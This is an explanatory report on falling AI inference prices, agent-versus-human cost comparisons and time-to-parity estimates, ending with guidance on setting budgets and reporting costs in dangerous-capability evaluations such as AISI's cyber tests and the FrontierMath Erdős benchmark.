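A cost comparison between an agent and a human expert is accurate only for the models and prices of its time. Updating an old comparison is difficult because it involves three prices that change in different ways. A model's list price usually changes little after its release. The fixed-capability price, which is the lowest price for a given level of performance, falls quickly as new models appear. The cost of running the newest model tends to rise.

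### One comparison, updated three ways

Suppose an agent solves half the tasks in a benchmark at $100 per attempt, and a human expert reliably does the same tasks for $100 each. A year later, someone updates the comparison in three ways.

| Agent | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original result | 50% | $100 | $200 | 2 |
| Same model, new list price | 50% | $90 | $180 | 1.8 |
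| Cheapest model with the original score | 50% | $12.50 | $25 | 1/4 |
| Newest model | 80% | $400 | $500 | 5 |

An employer satisfied with the original performance can now get it for a quarter of what the expert costs. Somebody would miss this saving by looking only at the newest model, which makes agents seem to have become much more expensive than people, or only at the original model, which makes it seem that little has changed. The newest model may still be worth its price for tasks the cheap one can't do.

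Real price and cost trends also depend on what is tracked. Zhu found that the list prices of individual models fell by about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. A new version of a model can also cost more to run than the one it replaces. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on Artificial Analysis' tests, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its caching charges by 75%.

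### Why the same performance gets cheaper

A company may cut a model's list price because a rival has released something better, or because it has found a cheaper way to run the model. The newest models cost more to run mainly because they are larger and reason for longer. The price of a fixed level of capability depends on more factors, several of which Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes.

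Each new generation of chips makes computing cheaper. Better software also lowers the cost of each token. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than writing them one at a time. Through distillation, developers can train a small model to imitate a large one's reasoning and sell similar performance at a lower price. Models can also learn to reach an answer in fewer tokens. Anthropic, for example, made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

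Competition lowers prices even when the technology stays the same. To separate its effect from that of technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues compared closed models with open-weight ones. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so a provider that charges much more than its costs should lose customers. The fall in open-weight prices should therefore mostly reflect technical progress, and if closed-model prices fall faster, the difference should reflect shrinking profit margins.

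Suppose the price of a given score falls 8-fold in a year among closed models and 5-fold among open-weight ones, while chips become 1.5 times cheaper. Competition then accounts for a factor of 8/5, or 1.6. Dividing the 5-fold fall by 1.5 leaves a factor of about 3.3 for algorithmic progress, which here means every technical improvement other than better chips. Using real data, Gundlach and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress at about 3-fold a year, more than either chips or competition contributed. The split is approximate because it assumes that open-weight and closed models improve at similar rates and that margins on open-weight models stay about the same.

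### The cost of reaching a benchmark score

For their main estimate, Gundlach and colleagues used records of how many tokens models needed on GPQA Diamond, a set of practice problems for AIME, and SWE-bench Verified. They multiplied each kind of token by the lowest price available at the time, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then removed every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted the equation

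ln(cost) = *a* + *b* × ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) + *d* × *t*,

where *s* is the score as a fraction and *t* is the time in years. The coefficient *d* gives the change in cost at a constant score. If *d* is −2, for example, the cost falls by a factor of *e*², or 7.4, each year.

The 5-fold to 10-fold range describes the best value available at each date. Including models that offered worse value almost halved the estimated price falls. The SWE-bench Verified result is much less certain than the others because it is based on only 19 models.

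The price fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues also estimated that GPQA Diamond scores would have risen about half as fast at constant cost, so roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. That share was much smaller on the other two benchmarks.

### Epoch AI's answer to Ord

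In February 2026, Epoch AI used the fixed-capability price to answer Ord, who had argued that the growing cost of running agents could become a lasting burden. Part of his argument was that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. A developer pays for training once, but longer outputs add to the cost of every task the model does.

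Epoch AI largely accepted this, but questioned whether the burden would last. Ord's comparison included only models that were among the best when they came out, so it could not show how much the cost of matching their performance later fell. On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost was still about a third as much. This is equivalent to costs falling about 5-fold a year, although the estimate comes from two models at one level of accuracy.

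The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6 but the cost fell by a factor of only about 3, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much as before. A buyer who compared only list prices would have thought the same mathematics had become more expensive.

Epoch AI also doubted Ord's estimate of how little reinforcement learning achieves. He calculated from an OpenAI chart that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times as much of this training. The chart's horizontal axes had no numbers, and the estimate relied on a few points. Better training methods could also change the slope, as one later study found at a much smaller scale.

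The reply does not settle whether the newest agents cost more than their predecessors. Using an agent for a task could cost more than using a person when agents first manage it, and much less two years later. In Epoch AI's example, an agent can first do a complicated software job for $50,000. If the price fell 10-fold per year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Redwood Research found that, in METR's data, agents already cost far less than people on tasks at the agents' 50% time horizons, so employers may have little reason to wait for prices to fall on those tasks.

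### A 13-fold fall per year

In September 2026, Epoch AI followed its reply with a larger study, *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), which tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The study found that this cost had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. At this rate, the cost after a year is about 8% of the original (0.53⁴), a fall of about 13-fold.

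The study's cost per question depends on the number of tokens as well as their price, so it captures savings from shorter reasoning. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the study, Roodman and Bye (2026) report falls of 7-fold to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16-fold to 19-fold on mathematics. They also report that prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given level, by an average of 66% per quarter (75-fold a year). Two years later, the average fall was 32% per quarter (4.7-fold a year). This may be because companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up, but the study did not test this explanation.

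The price fell much faster in the summary's main example than on average. o3 cost 30 cents per question for a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.0004 per question for the same score. That 725-fold fall amounts to more than 80-fold a year. The summary dates o3 to 31 January 2025, but OpenAI released o3-mini that day and o3 in April, so either the model or the date is wrong. The 75% score is adjusted for guessing and corresponds to 81.25% correct answers, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

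Roodman and Bye describe the 13-fold rate as a trend of the past five years, but the benchmark data begin in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the earlier part of the trend is an extrapolation that also draws on outside research. Only a buyer who kept switching to the cheapest suitable model would save as much as the study suggests. Most companies don't, partly because they have to test each new model before relying on it.

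### Prices across the whole market

Zhu estimated how the price per token changed across all the models on sale, not just the cheapest. He combined scores on many benchmarks into one capability scale and fitted a regression in which a model's price depends on its capability and the month. The month-to-month change estimated by the regression is the change in price at constant capability. Economists call this a hedonic index and have long used the method for computers.

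From January 2025 to July 2026, the average posted price of the models in Zhu's index rose by 0.07 a year in natural logarithms, but the models also became much more capable. At the prices charged for capability, that improvement was worth 0.58 a year. The price at constant capability therefore fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%).

The index fell in steps, with half of the fall in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano entered it. The models already on sale hardly changed price in those months. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, although the data are also compatible with a modest fall or rise. An annual rate can therefore make the decline look steadier than it was for buyers.

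Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task. The first version of the paper reported a per-task result, but the November 2026 version withdrew it. The data included only one measurement of each model's token use, taken in July or August 2026, which Zhu also had to apply to earlier months. The estimates ranged from large falls to large rises and covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, so they neither support nor contradict the 13-fold estimate.

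### Why the estimates differ

The table converts the main estimates to the same unit. A 2-fold fall means that the price halves each year.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | List prices of the same models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token at constant capability, all models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Epoch AI | Cost of 27% on FrontierMath | April to December 2025 | About 5-fold |
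| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of a benchmark score, cheapest route | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |

Counting tasks instead of tokens probably explains more of the gap than the fact that Zhu included the whole market while the others looked for the best value. Savings from shorter reasoning or a lower reasoning setting don't appear in a price per token. The choice of models can't account for most of the gap, because Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability, and it fell only 1.6-fold a year at one level and 2.3-fold at a higher one.

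The periods differ too. Zhu's includes the first seven months of 2026, when the index stopped falling. From February to December 2025, the index fell about 2.4-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman's data begin two years earlier than Zhu's.

The estimated fall in prices also depends heavily on how much weight each model gets. For 56 models with usage records on the marketplace OpenRouter, Zhu found that prices fell 7-fold in 2025 when each model counted equally, and 21-fold when popular models counted for more. These figures come from a small group of models and a simpler index, so they don't show what the main estimate would have been with such weights. However, they do suggest that heavy users of AI may have seen prices fall much more than they did for the average model on sale.

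Benchmark contamination could make all of these estimates too high. If a new model's training data included a benchmark's questions, the model may match an older one's score without matching its ability on other work. The cost of reaching a given score would then fall faster than the cost of the ability it is meant to measure. Zhu found that six of the nine benchmarks he could test behaved differently for models from different years. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other causes.

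Removing those six benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it reduced the estimated fall in prices from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold a year under one of Zhu's methods and from 2.1-fold to 1.4-fold under another. Under Zhu's main method, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. The estimates can change while the ranking stays the same because they depend on the size of the gaps between models. If new models are only slightly better than old ones, selling them at the same price amounts to a smaller price cut.

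Epoch AI earlier estimated that the price per token was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. It now considers that estimate weak evidence, because the estimate did not account for reasoning models and was probably especially vulnerable to contamination.

### Time to parity

If an agent costs *R* times as much as a human today and its cost falls *g*-fold each year, it will cost *R*/*g*^*t* times as much after *t* years. The two costs are equal when *g*^*t* = *R*, so the time to parity is

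*t* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*).

The table gives the result in years. Its first column uses Zhu's rate.

| Agent's cost ÷ human's cost | *g* = 1.7 | *g* = 5 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 13.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

At any of the three faster rates, an agent that costs 100 times as much as a person will cost the same within three years. Using 13-fold instead of 10-fold hardly changes the time, because it depends on the logarithm of the rate. Zhu's rate gives nine years, but it measures the price of a token across the market, not the cost of completing a task. The nine-year forecast therefore applies only to a buyer who gets the average price change and uses the same number of tokens every year.

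If the cost of a given score falls 10-fold a year, as in the first row, a cost ratio is wrong by a factor of two after less than four months.

Prices fall more slowly as a capability gets older, so a single rate is a simplification. Suppose an agent costs 100 times as much as a person. If the capability is two years old and its price keeps falling 4.7-fold a year, the agent will cost the same as the person in three years. If the capability is brand new and the rate slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, that will take about 1.4 years. Using the 13-fold average would predict equal cost too late for the new capability and too early for the old one.

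The formula also assumes that the agent's whole cost falls. Suppose the model costs $5,000 per success and a person costs $50. If the model's cost falls 10-fold each year, it matches the person's in two years. If an employer also spends $20 per success on checking the work, the model's cost has to fall to $30, which takes 2.2 years. If checking costs $50 or more, the agent never becomes cheaper than the person, however fast the model's price falls. The same problem arises when the agent rents machines for its experiments, because a shorter answer from the model doesn't make a training run cheaper.

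The human cost can also fall, for example when experts use AI to work faster. If it falls *h*-fold a year, the time to parity becomes ln(*R*) / (ln(*g*) − ln(*h*)). With *R* = 100, *g* = 10 and *h* = 1.2, parity takes 2.2 years instead of 2.0.

### Bringing an old comparison up to date

The simplest precaution is to date the prices and name their source. The source matters because switching sources can look like a change in price. Zhu took prices for August 2026 from live web pages and earlier prices from archived ones. Including August raised the estimated fall in log price from 0.51 to 0.73 a year, even though the typical model listed in both July and August had not changed price. The two sources listed different models. Zhu included August in the first version of the paper and removed it from the second.

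Readers also need the token counts to correct an old cost. Gundlach and colleagues could calculate past costs because Epoch AI had recorded those counts. They recommend that evaluators publish the cost of every benchmark run.

The invented bug-fixing run from earlier cost $1.50, including $0.62 for cached input. Suppose the provider cuts its prices by 20% for fresh input and output and by 60% for cached input. The same run now costs $0.95, or 37% less. A reader who knew the price cuts but only the total for the original run could tell that the new cost was between $0.60 and $1.20, but could not calculate it exactly.

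Repricing an old run this way doesn't require running the model again and keeps the score fixed, so it works well for updating the cost of a model that an employer still uses. But it accounts only for changes in list price, usually the slowest of the three trends. In the example at the start of this section, repricing would lower the cost per success from $200 to $180 and leave out the new model that costs $25. Repricing also assumes that the model would use the same number of tokens today, but developers can change how a model behaves without changing its name, and a better scaffold could reduce the number of steps.

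To find the current fixed-capability price, the evaluator has to run newer models on the same tasks. It makes sense to include the newest model and several cheap ones, because the cheapest model that matches the old score is often a small recent one. A sample of tasks may be enough to rule out the weakest candidates. With 100 randomly chosen tasks and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points.

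If the old tasks have been public for a year, newer models may have trained on them, so rerunning the comparison on unpublished tasks is safer. A scaffold designed for the old model may also work poorly with the new one. If the evaluator improves the scaffold too, the result shows what a buyer can get today, but some of the saving comes from the scaffold rather than the model.

Running the newest models is also expensive. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the overall cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose, even as the cost of reaching a given score fell. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as a challenge for anyone preparing for new capabilities. The first demonstration of a capability may require an expensive run, and an evaluator who waits for the price to fall will have less time to prepare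 before many others can afford the capability.

The human side of the comparison needs updating too, though usually less often unless the expert works with AI.

### Could prices stop falling?

Past price falls don't guarantee future ones, and some of the causes have limits. Epoch AI suggests that models below a certain size may not work well as agents, however developers train them. Heavily distilled models already seem more fragile than large ones, and this may not show up in benchmarks because distilled models do unusually well on them. There is also a limit to how far competition can lower prices, since a company can't cut its profit margin forever.

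Prices could even rise if companies are selling below cost. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr asks how much slower the fall would look after accounting for AI companies' losses. Those companies also have to recover the cost of training, and Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an estimate that this cost has risen about 3.5-fold a year for frontier models since 2020.

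A shortage of computing power is another possible cause. In November 2026, Epoch AI said that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, and estimated that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Tom's Hardware reported in September that token use had grown more than 25-fold over the previous year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a token from a small model needs much less computing than one from a large model. But if demand does keep growing faster than capacity, providers will have less reason to cut prices.

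So far, list prices show little sign of a general increase. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks. Talking Points Memo's *Losing Money But Making It Up in Volume?* quotes a newsletter from The Information saying that OpenAI and Anthropic cut the prices of their newest models by as much as half. *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus vite*, an article on the French site Developpez, reports that Silicon Data's index of token prices had fallen to 97 cents per million by 1 September 2026.

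Customers' bills can rise even while the price of a given level of capability falls. Tom's Hardware reports that many companies overspent their budgets after providers moved to per-token pricing in 2026. A higher bill may come from greater use, a new pricing scheme or a more expensive model, so it isn't by itself evidence that the price of the same capability has gone up.

Open-weight models make a large price increase less likely at performance levels they have already reached. If the developer of a closed model doubles its price, customers can switch to an open-weight model with a similar score, and nobody can withdraw the copies already downloaded. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered much of the best value at low and medium cost on GPQA Diamond. Closed models had most of the highest scores, so their developers have more power to raise prices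 at that level. Open-weight models would also cost more to run if chip rental prices rose.

Prices would fall more slowly if chips stopped getting cheaper and profit margins stopped shrinking. If algorithmic progress alone continued to cut prices 3-fold a year, an agent that costs 100 times as much as a person would take 4.2 years to match the person's cost, compared with two to three years at the rates Gundlach and colleagues measured. If the price of computing also doubled once, it would take about seven and a half months longer.

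## Setting budgets and reporting costs in a risk assessment

A company or government that tests a model for dangerous abilities must decide how much to spend on each attempt. If it spends too little, the model may fail at attacks it could have completed with more money. If it spends far more than a real attacker would, it may overstate the current danger, although falling prices could soon make the same attack affordable.

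### Attacks that need a large budget

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, in tests the institute ran with the security company Irregular, recent models performed better with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a later analysis of 71 cyber tasks by McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

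The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. A tester who stops at 2 million could miss a capability that warrants stronger safeguards, but pursuing the highest possible score takes more and more tokens for each added point.

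Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model.

Longer attacks need larger budgets. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that the attack would take an expert 20 hours, which works out at 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. At that rate, a 40-hour attack would need 60 million tokens. But AISI also says that week-long work takes billions of tokens, so a budget based on this rate could be more than ten times too small.

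Extra spending helps with some kinds of security work more than others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used completed runs to calculate what agents would have scored if a lower budget had stopped them earlier. It reports that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with the dollar budget, but that more spending brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive work. A budget large enough to measure a model's defensive skill may therefore be too small to measure its skill at attacking.

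AISI still uses a low limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons for security tasks, because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models easier to compare but understates what each one can do. For its other tests, AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks.

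### What $220,000 bought on the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that he considered both important and difficult for a benchmark by Epoch AI. An agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026), Adamczewski and Bloom report giving five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and GPT-6 Astra's 3% success rate.

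They also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other problems | 0 of 172 | None |

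All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. For the three problems that the benchmark run didn't count as solved, the figure is about $67,000 each. Somebody who reported only the cheapest success could claim that AI solves important open problems for $47. The blogger thezvi made a similar objection in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* to a price of $2,000 for OpenAI's results, because that price left out failed attempts and the cost of developing the model.

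The $10,000 average isn't the cost of solving a particular problem either. Astra solved problem 74 every time, at an average cost of $159, but solved none of the 56 others in 172 attempts. More attempts at those would probably have cost a lot without raising the score much.

If these were attacks instead of theorems, the two-problem result would better indicate what people with a few hundred dollars per attempt could do, while the five-problem result would matter more for a government that could afford to try everything. Reporting only the five-problem result would make these capabilities seem more widely affordable than they are, because each of the three extra problems cost more than $300 even when Astra succeeded.

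Even a $220,000 test didn't show everything AI could do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. An outside test of one model, however expensive, can't establish an upper limit on what a developer can do with another model.

The benchmark run also underestimated Astra's spending. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were about half as high. Failed attempts that appeared to cost $300 had really cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded a $405 solution to problem 1. The correction is imperfect because Astra's budget tool showed about $140 left when it had really spent $300, and Astra might have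 worked differently with the correct figure. The "roughly $20,000" for the run seems to assume that every attempt stopped at $300. Judging by the real cost of the failures, the run probably cost about $37,000.

The $300 also had to pay for writing the proof in Lean, which can be a huge job. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean. A safety test can understate a danger in the same way if it requires work that a real attacker could skip.

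### From an attacker's money to a test budget

A sensible budget starts from what the people who might misuse the model could spend. Suppose a criminal group would pay $1,000 to attack one company, and tokens cost $1 per million on average. The group could buy a billion tokens, enough for ten attempts of 100 million each. If the assessment has to remain valid for a year, and the price of a given capability falls tenfold in that time, the tester should spend up to $10,000 to see what $1,000 may buy a year from now.

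This margin mainly allows for future, cheaper models that match the tested one, because the list price of an existing model usually changes little. A company deciding only whether to release this model could use a smaller margin, but a government preparing its defences needs the full margin. Both should also record the results at lower budgets, which show how many people could afford the attack today.

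Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accepts part of this argument. It warns that other actors may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than the company puts into testing them, so evaluations need to be conservative. The company aims to use "appropriate" amounts of computing in its tests but doesn't give a figure. For AI research, though, the company doesn't expect other groups to try much harder than it does, so it may judge the risk partly by how much its models already speed up its own work.

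### Safety thresholds that mention cost

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such frameworks. Google DeepMind's has included a threshold for models that can automate the work of research teams at a comparable all-inclusive cost. The company revised its framework in April 2026, so the current threshold may not include cost.

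Other thresholds don't mention cost. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes another Google threshold, which a model reaches if it substantially accelerates AI progress beyond historical rates. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's threshold at the time was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but under the 2025 wording, a model that did this work for $10 million a year would have crossed the threshold. A clause requiring comparable cost would exclude that model until it became much cheaper to run.

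To see how such a clause works when prices fall tenfold in a year, suppose a research team costs $5 million a year and agents could do the same work for $50 million. Both would spend the same amount on computing for experiments, and that computing doesn't get cheaper. The table shows the agents' total cost divided by the team's.

| Yearly cost of experiments | Today | After six months | After one year |
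|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| $5 million | 5.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| $50 million | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The agents match the team's cost after a year in every row, even if they don't become any more capable. But if "comparable" means up to twice the human cost, the date when they qualify depends on which costs "all-inclusive" covers. Agents on a project with $50 million of experiments qualify today, while those in the top row need more than eight months. A framework with a cost clause should therefore specify which costs count and how close the agents' cost must be to the human team's.

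The timing of assessments also matters. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, and considers reassessing later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. A smaller model that does the same work for a tenth of the price might meet neither condition, yet it could be the first to meet a cost clause. The company says it may also assess models that are not at the frontier, and it uses "alert thresholds" to flag a capability that might reach a critical level before the next assessment. If assessments are six months apart and prices fall tenfold a year, an alert based on cost should go off when agents cost about three times as much as the team. For a new capability, whose price can fall 75-fold in its first year, it should go off when they cost almost nine times as much.

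The best argument for a cost clause is that agents which cost ten times as much as people won't replace many of them. But a company may pay more than the human cost if it can't hire enough good researchers. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents probably already cost more than many researchers do. A company that waits for equal cost also loses time it could have spent improving its security. A framework could avoid this by requiring preparations to start once agents can do the work at any price, and the strictest safeguards once the company can afford to run large numbers of agents.

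### How many agents one salary buys

Large numbers of agents may be affordable very soon after agents can do a job. At Redwood Research's cost ratio of 3%, one expert's salary would buy about 33 times as much of the same work from agents (1 ÷ 0.03). This figure refers to the amount of work, though it is often described as 33 agents per salary. If each agent works four times as fast as a person, about eight agents running at once would do the work of 33 people.

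The 3% covers only successful runs, so the next table adds failed runs and the ten-minute expert checks from the earlier example of a 1.6-hour task.

| Costs included | Cost ratio | Work per salary | Work per salary if model prices fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 3% | 33 people's | 333 people's |
| All runs | 6% | 17 people's | 167 people's |
| All runs and checking | 27% | 3.7 people's | 4.7 people's |

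The number of agents a budget buys therefore depends mostly on how much human checking they need. Someone who can test an attack automatically may get close to the 17 agents in the second row, but a company that has to read every result gets fewer than four.

These numbers don't apply to tasks the agents can't do. If half of a researcher's hours go on such tasks, agents can at most double the researcher's output, however many the company runs. Running more agents on the same problem may not help either, as the 172 failed attempts at the Erdős problems suggest. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that, across ten models, longer runs eventually stopped improving the results, and parallel runs were of limited use because the agents had trouble picking out their own correct answers.

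Work that has to be done in sequence also limits how much adding agents can shorten a project. Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, 40 of them spent on experiments that each depend on the result of the last. Dividing the other 60 days of work among 33 agents that work at human speed would shorten the project to about 42 days, and a thousand agents would still need about 40. Faster agents could shorten the chain of experiments, unless most of that time is spent waiting for training runs to finish. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls how far AI research can run in parallel a "critical and overlooked" factor in whether AI progress could ever run away.

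### A reporting checklist

In April 2026, AISI published its first test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack in The Last Ones. The table lists what a cost-aware risk assessment should report and what AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports for that attack.

| Item | What to report | AISI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What the model can do at any price, or at a given price | What it can do when somebody directs it and gives it access to a weakly defended network |
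| Budget | Limit per attempt and number of attempts | 100 million tokens, ten attempts |
| Tokens | Fresh input, cached input and output separately | Total tokens only |
| Price and date | Price of each kind of token, and when it applied | No prices |
| Failures | How many attempts failed, and how far they got | Seven of ten did not finish; the average over all ten was 22 of 32 steps |
| Human figure | Time, pay and how the evaluator measured them | An estimated 20 hours, no pay |
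| Whole curve | Score at every level of spending | Average steps at each number of tokens, with the range |
| Margin for cheaper models | What the same money may buy by the next assessment | None, though AISI expected more tokens to improve the results |

The evaluation handles the budget, the failures and the curve well. It also explains that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean the model could attack a well-defended company.

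The missing prices make it hard to judge who could afford the attack. At $120 an hour, an expert would cost $2,400 for 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, so its average cost per success would equal the expert's cost if each attempt cost $720, or $7.20 per million tokens for an attempt that used all 100 million. The hypothetical bug-fixing run described earlier averaged $0.68 per million. A model with list prices ten times as high could be slightly cheaper than the expert if it made equally good use of cached input. Readers could calculate the cost instead of guessing if AISI published the price and the split between kinds of token.

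The report should also state the exact version of the model. AISI's first test used a version of Claude Mythos Preview that was still improving at 100 million tokens and failed to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower. McFadyen and colleagues used a newer version with the same name, which completed both networks and levelled off within 100 million tokens on The Last Ones.
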